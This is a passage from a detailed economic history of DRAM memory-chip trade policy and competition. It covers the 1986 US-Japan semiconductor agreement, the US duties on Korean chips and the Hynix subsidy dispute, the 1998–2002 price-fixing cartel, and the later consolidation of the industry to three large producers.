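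EPROMs came under the same kind of price floor on the same date as DRAMs, but their price did not jump, so a floor alone was not enough to cause a surge. Irwin argues that because Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and other American firms had never left the EPROM business, Japanese makers had a much smaller share of it and much less power to raise the price by producing less. The comparison is imperfect because demand for EPROMs may also have grown more slowly than demand for DRAMs, but it suggests that the damage came from output cuts in a market where the restrained firms made most of the chips.

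Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated how much the agreement restrained Japanese firms. They used quarterly shipments from 1974 to 1992 for every firm that sold DRAMs to others, and inferred costs from prices and shipments. From the third quarter of 1987, after the American tariffs had persuaded Japanese firms to follow MITI's guidance, those firms behaved as if their costs had risen by about 25% on 64K and 256K chips. The effect was only about 6% on 1M chips, which were just entering production.

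If makers passed the whole 25% on to every buyer, a 256K chip that sold for $3.50 at the end of 1988 would have sold for $2.80 without the agreement. That is still more than the $2.20 it sold for two years earlier, and far more than the $1.24 that a buyer used to falling prices would have expected. The agreement would account for about 70 cents of the $2.26 difference between the expected price and the actual one, and market conditions for the rest. This calculation is rough, and the agreement's part could be smaller, because Irwin and Klenow attribute to the agreement anything that raised Japanese costs relative to other makers' after mid-1987, and a stronger yen may also have raised them.

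### From output guidance to collusion

A cartel has to agree on how much each member will produce, detect members that produce more, and penalize them. Japanese DRAM makers had trouble doing this on their own. Flamm found that before 1986 they had managed to hold back exports or output only after officials stepped in to calm a trade dispute. After the agreement, MITI's quarterly forecasts gave every maker the same production plan, its licensing system collected information on their exports, and the threat of American tariffs gave them all a reason to comply.

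Japanese chipmakers may have kept cooperating after MITI, Japan's trade ministry, began to intervene less in 1989, since American DRAM prices stayed well above estimates of the fair-value floors. Irwin thinks the trade restrictions worked as a "facilitating practice", a rule that makes it easier for competitors to coordinate. According to *Flawed Policy*, the political scientist Jeffrey Hart's 1997 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the main argument of Flamm's book *Mismanaged Trade* is that a cartel formed under MITI's guidance and later became purely private. Baldwin had argued earlier, in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, that the price floor forced makers to reduce capacity and turned the market into a cartel.

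A price above the floor does not prove this, because a shortage can also push prices above the floor, and the SIA cited the price as evidence of one. Evidence on costs is more useful. *An empirical evaluation of the 1986 Semiconductor Trade Arrangement* (Park, 2009) estimated the cost of making 1M chips and found that Japanese makers' profit margins were far higher than those competing firms would choose if they allowed for learning by doing. On average, however, the price was still no higher than the current cost of making one more chip.

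These two findings are consistent. In the earlier example of forward pricing, a chip that costs $10 in the maker's accounts has a true cost of $7, and competition would push its price towards $7. A price of $9 would be higher than competing firms would charge, but Commerce could still call it dumping because it is below the cost in the accounts. The agreement may therefore have encouraged collusion without ever ending what American law called dumping.

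Any such cooperation had limits, since DRAM prices began to fall sharply in early 1990. The evidence for it consists of prices and estimated costs, and includes no records of meetings like those behind the guilty pleas in a later DRAM cartel.

### Who gained and who lost

Japanese chipmakers gained most. Market analysts put their profit on 1M chips alone at $1.2 billion in 1988. The companies could spend it on research and better products, so a policy meant to restrain them also helped pay for their next generation of chips. Several opened factories in the United States, where the price floors did not apply.

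Only two American firms still sold DRAMs to other companies, and both did well. DRAMs may have provided as much as 60% of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988. Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and in 1989 it earned $106 million on sales of $446 million.

South Korean makers were outside the agreement and could sell at the higher world price with no limit on output. Irwin writes that this accelerated the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. Park infers that the agreement may have helped latecomers gain market share and join the race to develop the next generation of chips. But the Korean effort was under way before 1986. Goldberg and colleagues note that these three groups had 22 technology alliances with foreign firms, mostly American, between 1983 and 1985, and that the Korean government paid for most of the country's semiconductor research in the 1980s.

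None of the American companies that had abandoned DRAMs came back. In June 1989 six firms, including Intel, AMD, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment, put up $50,000 each to plan a joint DRAM maker called US Memories. Each owner had to buy a share of the output equal to half its stake, so a company with 5% of the venture would take 2.5% of its chips. IBM supported the plan, but Apple and Sun Microsystems would not commit to future purchases, and the venture collapsed in January 1990 for lack of money. Computer makers would benefit from a larger DRAM supply whether or not they committed to buy from the venture, but those that did risked overpaying if prices fell, which they soon did.

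The losers were the companies that bought chips. The economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott estimated that the agreement cost American buyers $1.2 billion, while American chip producers gained $260 million and foreign producers $835 million. (The buyers' loss happens to equal the 1988 profit on 1M chips, but one is an estimated effect of the policy and the other is all the profit on a single product.)

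The three figures add up to a net loss of about $105 million. This is the waste from purchases that buyers gave up and from chips made by higher-cost producers. Most of the $1.2 billion simply moved from one group to another. The United States alone lost much more than the net figure, $940 million, because $835 million went abroad. Much of that money would have stayed in the country under a tariff, so on these figures the choice of a price floor rather than a tariff cost the United States several times as much as the waste did.

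Hufbauer and Elliott estimated that the agreement added about 2,300 American semiconductor jobs. Buyers therefore paid about $520,000 for each job, in an industry whose average pay was about $34,000 in 1989. Irwin cites another rough calculation, in which computer makers lost one job for every DRAM job that the agreement saved. These figures are all rough and leave out buyers in other countries, any extra American sales in Japan and any long-run benefit of keeping chipmakers in business. The $1.2 billion that buyers paid is also rounded, so the net waste could easily be 50% smaller or larger.

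### Who got chips during the shortage

Purchasing managers told Flamm that in a severe shortage the critical issue was often getting enough chips at any price. Most contracts with large buyers were informal commitments to supply a certain quantity. The agreed price applied to the first delivery, and buyers could usually negotiate it down later. Sellers generally treated that price as a ceiling, but in 1987 and 1988 some cut or cancelled the quantities they had promised.

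Japanese chipmakers rationed their limited supply by customer. The political scientist Daniel Okimoto, whom Irwin quotes, described an "implicit hierarchy of customers" that put loyal, long-standing buyers ahead of occasional spot-market buyers. Prices for long-term customers in Japan hardly changed while American prices surged. Some American firms suspected that Japanese suppliers were punishing them for the agreement. Irwin thinks it more likely that the suppliers favoured old customers and avoided selling "too much" in the United States, where every shipment was politically sensitive.

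A company without such ties could buy from a newcomer such as Samsung or on the spot market. Korean sellers charged about 11% more than Japanese ones for comparable 1M chips in Flamm's sample, and he suggests that they were serving customers whom other makers' long-term contracts did not cover. Chips from the spot market often needed extensive testing. By one industry estimate, approving even a second supplier for a part already in use cost around $120,000, which a start-up could afford much less easily than IBM.

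Averages based on contract prices leave out much of this burden. In Flamm's example, spot sales make up 25% of buyers' spending in the base year. If spot prices quadruple while all other prices double, total costs rise to two and a half times their old level, a quarter more than an index of the other prices would indicate. Small buyers, who depended most on the spot market, paid most of the difference.

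### The computer makers organize

Chip buyers had complained since the first price floors in 1986, and one, Tektronix, wanted the agreement revoked altogether. But they had no organization of their own. The main electronics trade group included chipmakers, and another had Japanese members. When Tandem Computers asked the main group in July 1988 to seek "significant modifications", the group essentially ignored the request.

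The surge in memory chip prices led the chief executives of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem to found the Computer Systems Policy Project (CSPP) in early 1989. They soon invited other computer makers to join for $50,000 each. The group copied the chipmakers' successful approach, in which chief executives lobbied in person with the support of a small staff. Its first project was the semiconductor agreement. When the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the government to name Japan as a priority target for retaliation, the CSPP opposed the request and said the agreement should not be extended.

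The US Trade Representative could not negotiate for two American industries that wanted opposite things, so it told them to agree on a position themselves. The chipmakers wanted to keep the whole agreement. The computer makers wanted to end the price floors but cared little about the market-share target, as long as any retaliation did not hurt them, so the two groups were able to compromise. In October 1990 they jointly declared the floors a "success" and proposed ending them while keeping a fast track for new dumping complaints. They also proposed keeping the 20% target and giving Japan until the end of 1992 to meet it.

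The new agreement of 4 June 1991 followed this plan closely. It moved the target from the secret letter into the public text, but only as an American "expectation", not a guarantee, ceiling or floor. In exchange, the United States lifted its last $165 million in tariffs. The American computer industry now paid less for protection, and the remaining obligation fell on Japanese companies, which had taken no part in the bargain.

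### Did the 20 percent target work?

Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market rose from 8.5% before the agreement to 13.6% by the third quarter of 1989. It then stalled and was 13.4% in early 1991. In March 1992 the SIA warned that the agreement was "at the threshold of failure", but the share reached 20.2% in the fourth quarter of that year.

Hart reports that Flamm, who was otherwise hostile to the agreement, found that American sales in Japan had improved across all types of device. This counts against some critics' suggestion that Japanese customers had simply come to need more of what Americans made best, such as Intel's microprocessors. Irwin credits the improvement to MITI, which surveyed companies' purchasing plans and pressed them to buy more foreign chips, and to the American firms that had expanded their operations in Japan. Hart adds that Sematech, a research consortium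 that the US government and chipmakers had financed since 1988, may have improved American products.

The weak Japanese economy also helped raise the foreign share. If Japanese companies buy 100 units of chips, 16 of them foreign, and then cut domestic purchases by 20 units, the foreign share rises to 20% with no increase in foreign sales. The actual share soon slipped again, to nearly 18% in mid-1993, and the new US Trade Representative, Mickey Kantor, asked for "emergency" talks.

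The target probably increased foreign sales, but it did not create the self-sustaining market that the SIA had promised. The association had once said that competition would take over after the foreign share reached 20%. When the share reached that level, a Texas Instruments spokesman welcomed the prospect of less government involvement, but the SIA quickly said it did not support giving up targets. European chipmakers asked for their own target of 5%. A MITI official said Japan would never again negotiate this kind of agreement.

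### Learning as an argument for protection

The welfare figures above could leave out the agreement's main purpose. If the experience chipmakers gain also helps other American firms or future products, buyers might gain from paying more for a few years to keep an American industry alive. The SIA made this case for DRAMs in 1983, calling them the "bellwether" product that reduced costs in nearly every other kind of chip.

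Irwin and Klenow tested it on seven generations of DRAM, from 4K to 16M. They measured a firm's experience as

$$E = Q + \alpha\,(W - Q),$$

where $Q$ is all the chips of a generation that the firm has made so far, $W$ is what the whole world has made, and $\alpha$ is the value of another firm's chip compared with one's own. They found that unit cost falls by about 20% each time $E$ doubles and that $\alpha$ is roughly 0.3. Firms learned as much from foreign makers as from domestic ones.

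If each chip made by others adds 0.3 as much experience as one of its own, a firm that has made 10 million of the world's 100 million chips has experience equal to $10 + 0.3 \times 90 = 37$ million chips. Making another 10 million itself lowers its cost by about 7%. If a rival makes them instead, the firm's cost falls by about 2.5%, whether the rival is in Texas or Osaka. The firm keeps most of the benefit of its own production, so it has a strong reason to invest without government help. The benefit that reaches other firms helps Japanese and Korean firms as much as American ones, so it gives a government no reason to favour domestic producers.

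The paper also found that Japanese firms learned no faster than others. Experience with one generation of DRAM clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Seven new firms entered the market with the 64K chip, while five experienced ones left. Since each generation lasts three to five years, an advantage won through protection would soon expire.

A later study by Park finds no significant spillovers between makers of 1M chips, which is further evidence that firms keep the benefit of their own learning. Goldberg and colleagues find that in contract chipmaking, experience with one technology lowers the cost of others in the same factory. If that held for memory, protection could have longer-lasting effects than Irwin and Klenow's results suggest. Goldberg and colleagues attribute the cross-border spillovers in their data to deliberate cooperation, such as licensing, joint research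 and contact with shared customers. Firms and governments can withhold this cooperation, so a country cannot count on learning from others' subsidies.

Even a sound argument based on learning by doing would favour policies that increase production, such as the subsidies that Goldberg and colleagues study. The 1986 agreement instead reduced output at the firms that made most of the world's DRAMs, which slowed the accumulation of experience everywhere. Baldwin argues that the price floor ignored the learning curve and so harmed American industry more than Japanese industry.

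American chipmakers recovered after 1986, but mostly outside memory. Irwin attributes the recovery to their move into microprocessors and custom chips and thinks the agreement had little to do with it. He worked for the president's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987, while the government was negotiating and enforcing the agreement, and is one of its firmest critics. The main evidence that the agreement helped is Micron, now one of the three companies that make nearly all the world's DRAM. Higher prices came when it was small and had just been through a ruinous slump. Without the agreement, a 256K chip might have cost about $2.80, but even at that price Micron would have been selling into a rising market.

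## Duties on Korean memory chips, 1992–2008

The next American dispute over memory prices was with South Korea, whose chipmakers had expanded while the 1986 agreement held back Japanese output. This time the United States used ordinary import duties instead of a negotiated price floor. Micron asked for duties in 1992 because it considered Korean prices unfairly low, and again in 2002 because Korean banks had rescued a failing rival.

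### The dumping case of 1992

Micron filed its complaint against Korean DRAMs of one megabit and larger in April 1992. In October, the US Commerce Department announced preliminary dumping margins based on information from Micron. The Korean makers then submitted their own production costs, which eliminated most of the calculated dumping. Commerce revised the figures twice more, first to correct clerical errors and then after appeals in court. The first two columns below come from Irwin, and the last two come from the World Trade Organization ruling *United States – Anti-Dumping Duty on Dynamic Random Access Memory Semiconductors* (1999).

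| Company | October 1992 | March 1993 | May 1993 | August 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 87.40% | 0.74% | 0.82% | 0.22% |
| Goldstar (later LG Semicon) | 52.41% | 4.97% | 4.97% | 4.28% |
| Hyundai | 5.99% | 7.19% | 11.16% | 5.15% |

All four columns come from one investigation. Samsung's margin fell so low that Commerce treated it as zero, while Hyundai's almost doubled and then halved. The preliminary rates in the first column still mattered, because importers have to post security at those rates while a case continues. In May 1993 the US International Trade Commission split three to three on whether the imports had injured American industry. A tie counts as a finding of injury, so the duties took effect.

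### Why Micron preferred a duty to a deal

In January 1993, while the high preliminary margins still stood, Korea offered an agreement modelled on the 1986 agreement. Korean chipmakers would monitor the prices of their exports to the United States. The Korean government would promise "demonstrable and measurable results" in raising Korean purchases of American chips and chipmaking equipment, cut its chip tariff and protect American chip designs better. The Clinton administration, which took office that month, said it wanted agreements of this kind. But Micron opposed the offer, Commerce followed Micron's wishes, and the US Trade Representative ignored the offer.

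Micron had good reason to prefer a duty to a price floor. Suppose a Korean maker's chip costs $8 to make, including the cost of the plant, and sells for $10. If a price floor raises the American price to $12.50, the Korean maker's profit rises from $2 a chip to $4.50. If a 25% duty raises the American price to the same $12.50, the Korean maker still receives $10 and earns $2. Micron can charge $12.50 either way, but under the duty its rival has less than half as much profit to spend on its next factory.

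Micron made almost nothing but DRAMs, so the rest of the offer was worth little to it. Other American chip and equipment companies would have gained most from a more open Korean market. A duty was also easier for one company to obtain and defend. Computer makers had just forced the price floors out of the agreement with Japan, and they could have campaigned against a new floor.

The gamble mostly failed because the final duties were far too low to keep Korean chips out. Korean companies supplied about 15% of all American semiconductor imports in 1989 and 16–18% in 1995–2000, while the duty order was in force (Bown 2020, *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*). These figures cover all chips, not only memory, but they show no sign of a barrier.

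Antidumping duties also have a weakness for petitioners, because an exporter can escape them by charging more. Commerce found no dumping by LG Semicon or Hyundai in three consecutive annual reviews, but the reviews do not show why. The two companies may have raised their American prices and kept the extra money, as Japanese makers had under the price floors, or market prices may have been high enough that the order had no effect on them.

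Commerce nevertheless refused to end the order in 1997, because its rules also required a finding that future dumping was unlikely. Korea complained to the WTO, a panel ruled against the American test in 1999, and the United States removed the duties in 2000. In Europe, the same three Korean companies instead agreed to raise their prices under threat of tariffs, and that arrangement lasted until 1997.

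### The rescue of Hynix

Hyundai and LG merged their chip businesses in 1999 to form Hynix. When the technology boom collapsed soon afterwards, the company could not pay its debts. Its creditors were mainly Korean banks, many of which the government had taken over during the Asian financial crisis of 1997. In October 2001 the creditors exchanged some of Hynix's debt for shares, forgave some, and turned some into a five-year interest-free loan.

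Micron and Hynix announced in April 2002 that Micron would buy Hynix's DRAM business, but Hynix's board vetoed the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Semiconductor Industry and South Korea's Hynix Corporation*. On 1 November Micron asked for countervailing duties, which offset foreign subsidies, on chips from Hynix and Samsung. In a second rescue in December, Hynix's creditors swapped another 1.86 trillion won of debt for shares. They also postponed repayment of 3.29 trillion won until 2006 and lowered the interest rate on it from 6.5% to 3.5%, adding the difference to the debt.

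For Micron, a countervailing duty had an advantage over an antidumping duty. The size of a countervailing duty depends on the subsidy, so Hynix could not escape it by raising prices. Micron also had factories or subsidiaries in Britain and Japan, which gave it legal standing to ask for duties there.

| Market | Petitioners | First rate | Later rate | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Micron | 44.29%, August 2003 | Subsidy found negligible for 2007 | August 2008 |
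| European Union | Micron Europe, Infineon | 34.8%, August 2003 | 32.9%, April 2006 | December 2007 |
| Japan | Elpida, Micron Japan | 27.2%, January 2006 | 9.1%, September 2008 | April 2009 |

The American rate was 57% in the preliminary finding, 44.71% in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Final Affirmative Countervailing Duty Determination* (2003), and, after a correction, 44.29% in the department's *Notice of Countervailing Duty Order* (2003). Commerce put Samsung's subsidy at 0.04% and excluded the company, and the EU set Samsung's rate at zero. The duties therefore applied only to the weaker of Korea's two DRAM makers.

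### Whether the banks' rescue was a subsidy

Under WTO rules, a subsidy is a government financial contribution that benefits a particular company or industry. Money from a private bank also counts if the government "entrusted or directed" the bank to provide it. The dispute was over whether Korea's government had done this or whether the banks were trying to recover what they could of their loans.

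The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 320/2008* (2008) sets out the case against Korea in most detail. The creditors' council needed a 75% majority, and the government held stakes of more than a fifth in banks that together had at least 75% of the votes. The government's official position was that the creditors should either sell Hynix or rescue it. The regulation also cites evidence, including an interview with the head of the lead creditor bank, that officials wanted all communication about Hynix to be oral so that nobody could trace it. The banks' own credit ratings classed Hynix as in default, and one bank saw no possibility of recovery, yet they all approved the second rescue.

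Hynix replied that its creditors had made "commercially reasonable decisions" and that foreign banks would have done the same. The creditors later sold their shares at a considerable profit. The Council answered that this was hindsight and that Hynix had survived only because of the subsidies.

The banks had already written off 80–90% of Hynix's debt, which supports both sides. The Council took this to show that no sensible lender would have put more into the company. But a lender that expects to recover only 10–20% of a loan gives up little by exchanging it for shares, and private creditors make such swaps too. The Council's best reply was that the banks held these bad loans partly because they had taken part in the first rescue, which it also regarded as a subsidy.

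The size of the subsidy, like its existence, was open to dispute. The banks accepted shares at 435 won each, but the market price was 280 won on the day they decided and 167 won the following April. Hynix argued that the value of the shares should be subtracted from the subsidy. That would have reduced the benefit from the swap to about 0.7 trillion won at the first market price or 1.1 trillion won at the second. The Council counted the full 1.86 trillion won, because issuing the shares had cost Hynix almost nothing and no private investor would have bought them.

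### What the WTO decided and how the duties ended

Korea challenged all three duties. In the American case, a panel first found that the evidence did not show that the government had directed the banks. The WTO's Appellate Body reversed this finding in June 2005 because the panel had judged each piece of evidence separately instead of as a whole. The 44% duty stayed in place (USTR, *United States Wins WTO Semiconductor Case*, 2005). According to Prusa's comment on *US – Countervailing Duty Investigation of DRAMS*, the United States did not appeal the panel's ruling on whether the American authorities had blamed Hynix for harm that had other causes.

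The European case lowered the duty by only 1.9 percentage points. According to antidumping.vn's *Japan's Gov't Reviews Duty on Hynix DRAM* (2008), the WTO accepted in December 2007 that Korea's government had been involved but told Japan to correct its duty, and Japan cut the rate by two-thirds.

The EU spread the benefit of each large one-off subsidy over five years, the normal life of chipmaking equipment. By this calculation, the first rescue stopped benefiting Hynix on 1 January 2006. The remaining subsidy, from the second rescue, was worth 6.8% of the company's sales. The EU still charged 32.9% or more until the end of 2007, so for two years its duty was nearly five times the subsidy it later said remained. Japan began charging its own duty on 27 January 2006, less than four weeks after the benefit of the first rescue had ended by the EU's calculation.

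The American duty ended because no American company remained to defend it in the review that the law required after five years. Micron at first said it would take part but withdrew on 1 August 2008. The U.S. Department of Commerce then had to revoke the duty order, according to its *Dynamic Random Access Memory Semiconductors From the Republic of Korea* (2008). No agency had to decide whether Hynix was still subsidized or whether its chips would harm American industry again.

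### Where Hynix's chips went

A duty on only one DRAM maker tends to redirect trade instead of raising prices. If Samsung sells a chip in the United States for $10 with no duty, Hynix must match that price, and after a 44.29% duty it would receive $6.93. Hynix can get close to $10 for the same chip in Taiwan or China, so it sells there, and other makers send more chips to the United States. The US Treasury collects little revenue, and American buyers pay about the same as before.

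Buyers in the protected markets can avoid the duties as long as untaxed makers can supply them. If Hynix made 20 of every 100 chips and the United States bought 30, the other makers' 80 would be enough to meet American demand. The 1986 agreement had left buyers no such alternative. Hynix also still had a large market when the United States, the EU and Japan all imposed duties at once. By Bown's figures, the three together took half of the world's semiconductor imports in 1995, and their share was falling as electronics production moved to other parts of Asia.

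Hynix could also supply the protected markets from outside Korea, and it owned a factory in the United States. The American order covered chips made from wafers processed in Korea, wherever they were packaged, but not chips made from wafers processed elsewhere, even if Hynix packaged them in Korea.

Europe's duty had a larger gap. Memory modules made up 73% of the EU's DRAM imports. A module counted as a product of the country where it was assembled if at least 45% of its value came from there. Otherwise, it counted as a product of the country that supplied most of its materials. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2116/2005* (2005) describes modules that importers declared as non-Korean although they contained chips from Korean companies subject to the duty. Importers declared many DRAMs as coming from Malaysia and Hong Kong, which had no factories able to make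 the chips. Assembly there was unlikely to add 45% of a module's value, so some of these declarations were probably false.

In December 2005 the EU began to tax modules from other countries according to the share of their value that came from Hynix's Korean chips. The rate was zero below 10% and rose in steps to 17.4% at 50% or more. Importers now had to declare who had made the chips. eWeek reported that the petition in Japan, where the duty came later, already covered other companies that bought Hynix chips and sold them there. The European evidence proves that Hynix chips were entering the EU through other countries, but it does not show how many.

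### Prices and survivors

There is no good estimate of how the Korean duties affected memory prices. Bown concludes only that protection in these years caused "at least temporary periods of lower trade" in memory. A more precise estimate is difficult because the industry was coming out of a deep slump when the duties began. Prices just before the duties are also a poor baseline, because American prosecutors were investigating the main DRAM makers for suspected price-fixing up to mid-2002. Chips were easy to redirect, which suggests that any price increase was small and far below the rate of the duty.

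The effect on the number of makers is easier to judge. The duties did not drive Hynix out of the market. It returned to profit in 2005, while the American and European duties were in force, and refinanced its debts that July with loans from Korean and foreign banks. By April 2009, when Japan dropped its duty, Hynix was the world's second-largest memory maker, according to IndustryWeek's *Japan to Scrap Chip Tariff on Hynix* (2009).

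The rescue and the board's veto mattered much more. In 2000 four companies (Samsung, Micron, Hynix and Infineon) supplied about 80% of the world's DRAM. If Micron had bought Hynix's business in 2002, only three would have been left, and the same could have happened if the banks had let Hynix fail. Chip buyers therefore benefited from the subsidy, which kept a large supplier in the market. But Hynix's rivals had a fair complaint. When an industry has too many factories, someone has to close one, and a government that saves its own company pushes the loss onto competitors abroad. Two of the companies that petitioned against Hynix, Elpida and Infineon's memory business (by then called Qimonda), later went bankrupt.

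## Price fixing, bankruptcies and the fall to three large producers, 1998–2023

Micron and Hynix opposed each other in the subsidy cases of 2002, but they had fixed prices together in the years before. By the longest dating, the DRAM cartel lasted from 1 July 1998 to 15 June 2002. Sales managers ran it by talking to their competitors, without a trade ministry setting production targets or holding up export licences.

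### How the cartel worked

Dell, Gateway and other computer makers complained to the US Department of Justice that inflated memory prices were cutting into their profits. The department began to investigate in 2002 and served a grand jury subpoena on Micron that June, the month the charged conspiracy ended. A Micron regional sales manager withheld and altered documents covered by the subpoena, and later spent six months in home detention for obstruction of justice.

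According to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005), the makers met to agree on prices for Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Apple, IBM and Gateway, and then sent those customers matching quotations. They also exchanged sales figures to check that everyone had kept to the agreed prices.

The charges describe an agreement on prices but not on output, and without limits on output the cartel was fragile. Suppose the makers agree to quote Dell $5 a chip and the spot price then falls to $3. Each maker has unsold chips and would gain by secretly offering Dell $4.50, so the makers have to keep checking one another's prices. MITI's production cuts in 1987, by contrast, had targeted the surplus.

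Four companies pleaded guilty or agreed to:

| Company | Plea | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon (Germany) | October 2004 | $160 million |
| Hynix (South Korea) | May 2005 | $185 million |
| Samsung (South Korea) | October 2005 | $300 million |
| Elpida (Japan) | January 2006 | $84 million |

By the end of 2006 prosecutors had also charged 18 people, according to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Korean Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006). Those who admitted price fixing accepted prison terms of four to ten months. Samsung later promoted one of them to head its German business and then its European business.

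Micron is missing from the table because it cooperated with the investigators and was not fined. News reports often get this wrong. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026), for example, lists Micron among the companies that pleaded guilty. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine chipmakers a total of €331 million for the same cartel and gave Micron immunity for reporting it. One of the nine was Nanya of Taiwan. Micron had asked for American anti-dumping duties on Taiwanese DRAMs in 1998, the year the cartel began, but Bown records that the United States imposed none because it found no injury to its domestic industry.

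Five of the nine were Japanese, which fits the theory that Japan's makers learned to cooperate under the 1986 agreement. But the three largest American fines went to Korean and German companies, which the agreement had never bound.

### What the cartel cost its customers

According to BetaNews' *Samsung Guilty of Memory Price Fixing* (2005), Thomas Barnett, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, said the cartel had led at least two computer makers to raise prices, while others kept prices steady and installed less memory. BetaNews also wrote that memory had stayed expensive while the technology industry crumbled. That is hard to reconcile with Hynix's near-collapse in 2001, but a cartel can overcharge even in a falling market, because the overcharge is the difference between the actual price and the price competition would have produced.

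The size of that gap is uncertain, and the penalties give only a sense of scale. *California v. Infineon Technologies* (2020), from NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, lists settlements of $113 million with Samsung and Winbond, a Taiwanese maker, and $173 million with the other defendants. These settlements and the four corporate fines total about $1 billion.

American DRAM sales were $7.7 billion in 2004. At that rate, sales over the 38 months covered by the charge against Samsung would have come to about $25 billion, and an average overcharge of 4% would have covered these penalties. The overcharge needed was actually higher, because sales must have been lower in the slump of 2001 and the six computer makers bought only part of the total. If they bought half, it would have been 8%.

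### Qimonda and Elpida

Bown notes that 32 firms made DRAMs at some point between 1974 and 1992. Many then left the industry through mergers. Texas Instruments sold its memory business to Micron in 1998. NEC and Hitachi combined their memory businesses in 1999 to form Elpida, which took over Mitsubishi's in 2003. Each slump also left the survivors with less cash for the next generation of factories.

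Infineon separated its memory business into a new company, Qimonda, in 2006. Memory makers had built too many fabs for the PC market, and the financial crisis of 2008 then cut demand. Infineon, the German state of Saxony and a Portuguese bank put together a €325 million rescue in December 2008, but Qimonda still filed for insolvency in January 2009.

Elpida got more help, with ¥140 billion in aid and loans from the Japanese government and banks in 2009, which kept it in business for three more years. In 2011 the price of a standard 2-gigabit chip fell by 85%. PC demand was weak, and floods in Thailand had closed hard-disk factories, so PC makers could not build as many PCs. The strong yen also hurt Elpida. A chip that costs ¥100 to make and sells for $1 earns ¥20 when a dollar buys ¥120, as it did in 2007, and loses more than ¥20 at the 2011 rate of under ¥80.

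Elpida filed for bankruptcy on 27 February 2012 with liabilities of ¥448 billion, about $5.5 billion. Micron agreed to buy it for ¥200 billion and completed the purchase in July 2013. Elpida's main factory, in Hiroshima, kept running under Micron, so the bankruptcy removed little capacity from the market. But buyers lost a supplier that set its own prices and expansion plans.

| Date | Largest makers | Combined share of DRAM sales |
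|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Samsung, Micron, Hynix, Infineon | about 80% |
| 2011 | Samsung, Hynix, Elpida, Micron | about 90% |
| 2018 | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | about 95% |
| 2024 | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | more than 95% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | more than 91% |

The last figure comes from a complaint against the three companies and may not be comparable with the others. Part of the decline probably reflects the growth of ChangXin Memory, a Chinese maker that began production in 2019.

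Newcomers are rare because a modern chip factory can cost more than $10 billion and a new maker starts without the experience that lowers costs. Trade policy stopped at least one newcomer, the Chinese company Fujian Jinhua, which was about to start making DRAM when the United States cut off American equipment sales to it in October 2018. Micron had accused the company of stealing its designs.

### The boom of 2016–18 and the slump of 2022–23

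DRAM prices nearly tripled between June 2016 and January 2018 as phones and servers used more memory and makers added capacity slowly. Retail prices of PC memory kits roughly doubled, as would be expected if chips had made up half the price of a kit and sellers passed on the full increase in chip costs.

The three companies' accounts show how much money was at stake. Their figures include flash storage and, for Samsung, other chips:

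| Company and measure | 2016 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung's chip division, operating profit | ₩13.6 trillion | ₩44.6 trillion | −₩14.9 trillion |
| SK Hynix, operating profit | ₩3.3 trillion | ₩20.8 trillion | −₩7.7 trillion |
| Micron, net profit (fiscal year) | −$0.3 billion | $14.1 billion | −$5.8 billion |

The boom drew complaints in two countries. American consumers filed a class action in April 2018, accusing the three makers of agreeing to restrict supply. In May, officials from China's market regulator visited the companies' Chinese offices, and in November a senior official said the inquiry had found a great deal of evidence. DRAM prices were falling by then, and no penalty followed. China was a large buyer with an interest in cheaper memory and was trying to build its own DRAM industry, so the inquiry is weak evidence of a cartel.

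In the next slump, the contract price of a standard 8-gigabit chip fell from about $3.40 in early 2022 to $1.30 in September 2023. SK Hynix and Micron announced production cuts within three weeks of each other in late 2022. Samsung maintained production until 7 April 2023, when it announced a cut and reported a 96% fall in quarterly profit.

Samsung's delay in cutting output counts against the view that the three producers act together. A cartel would have wanted its largest member to cut first, because Samsung's output had the most effect on price. The slump is also evidence against a lasting agreement, since the three had built enough capacity to drive their own prices down sharply.

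### Why three makers can hold back without an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. It does not forbid a company from deciding on its own to produce less, even if it expects its rivals to do the same. American lawyers call this conscious parallelism.

With few sellers, it can pay each of them to expand slowly. An additional chip brings in the market price $P$, but it also lowers the price of every chip that the maker already sells. If the maker has a share $s$ of the market and buyers' price elasticity is $\varepsilon$, the additional revenue is

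$$P\left(1 - \frac{s}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

A new fab takes years to build, which gives buyers time to adjust, so suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 instead of the 0.1 used earlier for a sudden shortage. Suppose also a chip costs $8 to make, including the cost of the plant. A maker with a tenth of the market gains from building once the price reaches $10. A maker with a quarter of the market needs a price of $16, and one with a third needs $24.

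These prices are based on the assumption that each maker expects its rivals to stay at their present size. A maker that expects a rival to expand may expand too, to avoid losing customers, and the glut of 2022 suggests that this happens. But the example shows why a court cannot infer a conspiracy from slow expansion alone.

Judge Jeffrey White dismissed the 2018 class action, finding in 2020 that a conspiracy explained rising prices no more plausibly than parallel strategies by similar companies in a concentrated market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix Win Antitrust Appeal Over DRAM Prices* (2022). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, upheld the dismissal in March 2022. In May it refused to reconsider, according to *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers* (2022) by O'Melveny, the law firm that defended Samsung.

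Plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement therefore need "plus factors", facts that are hard to explain if each firm acted independently in its own interest. One example is a move so risky without a prior agreement "that no reasonable firm would make the challenged move".

### The lawsuit of 2026

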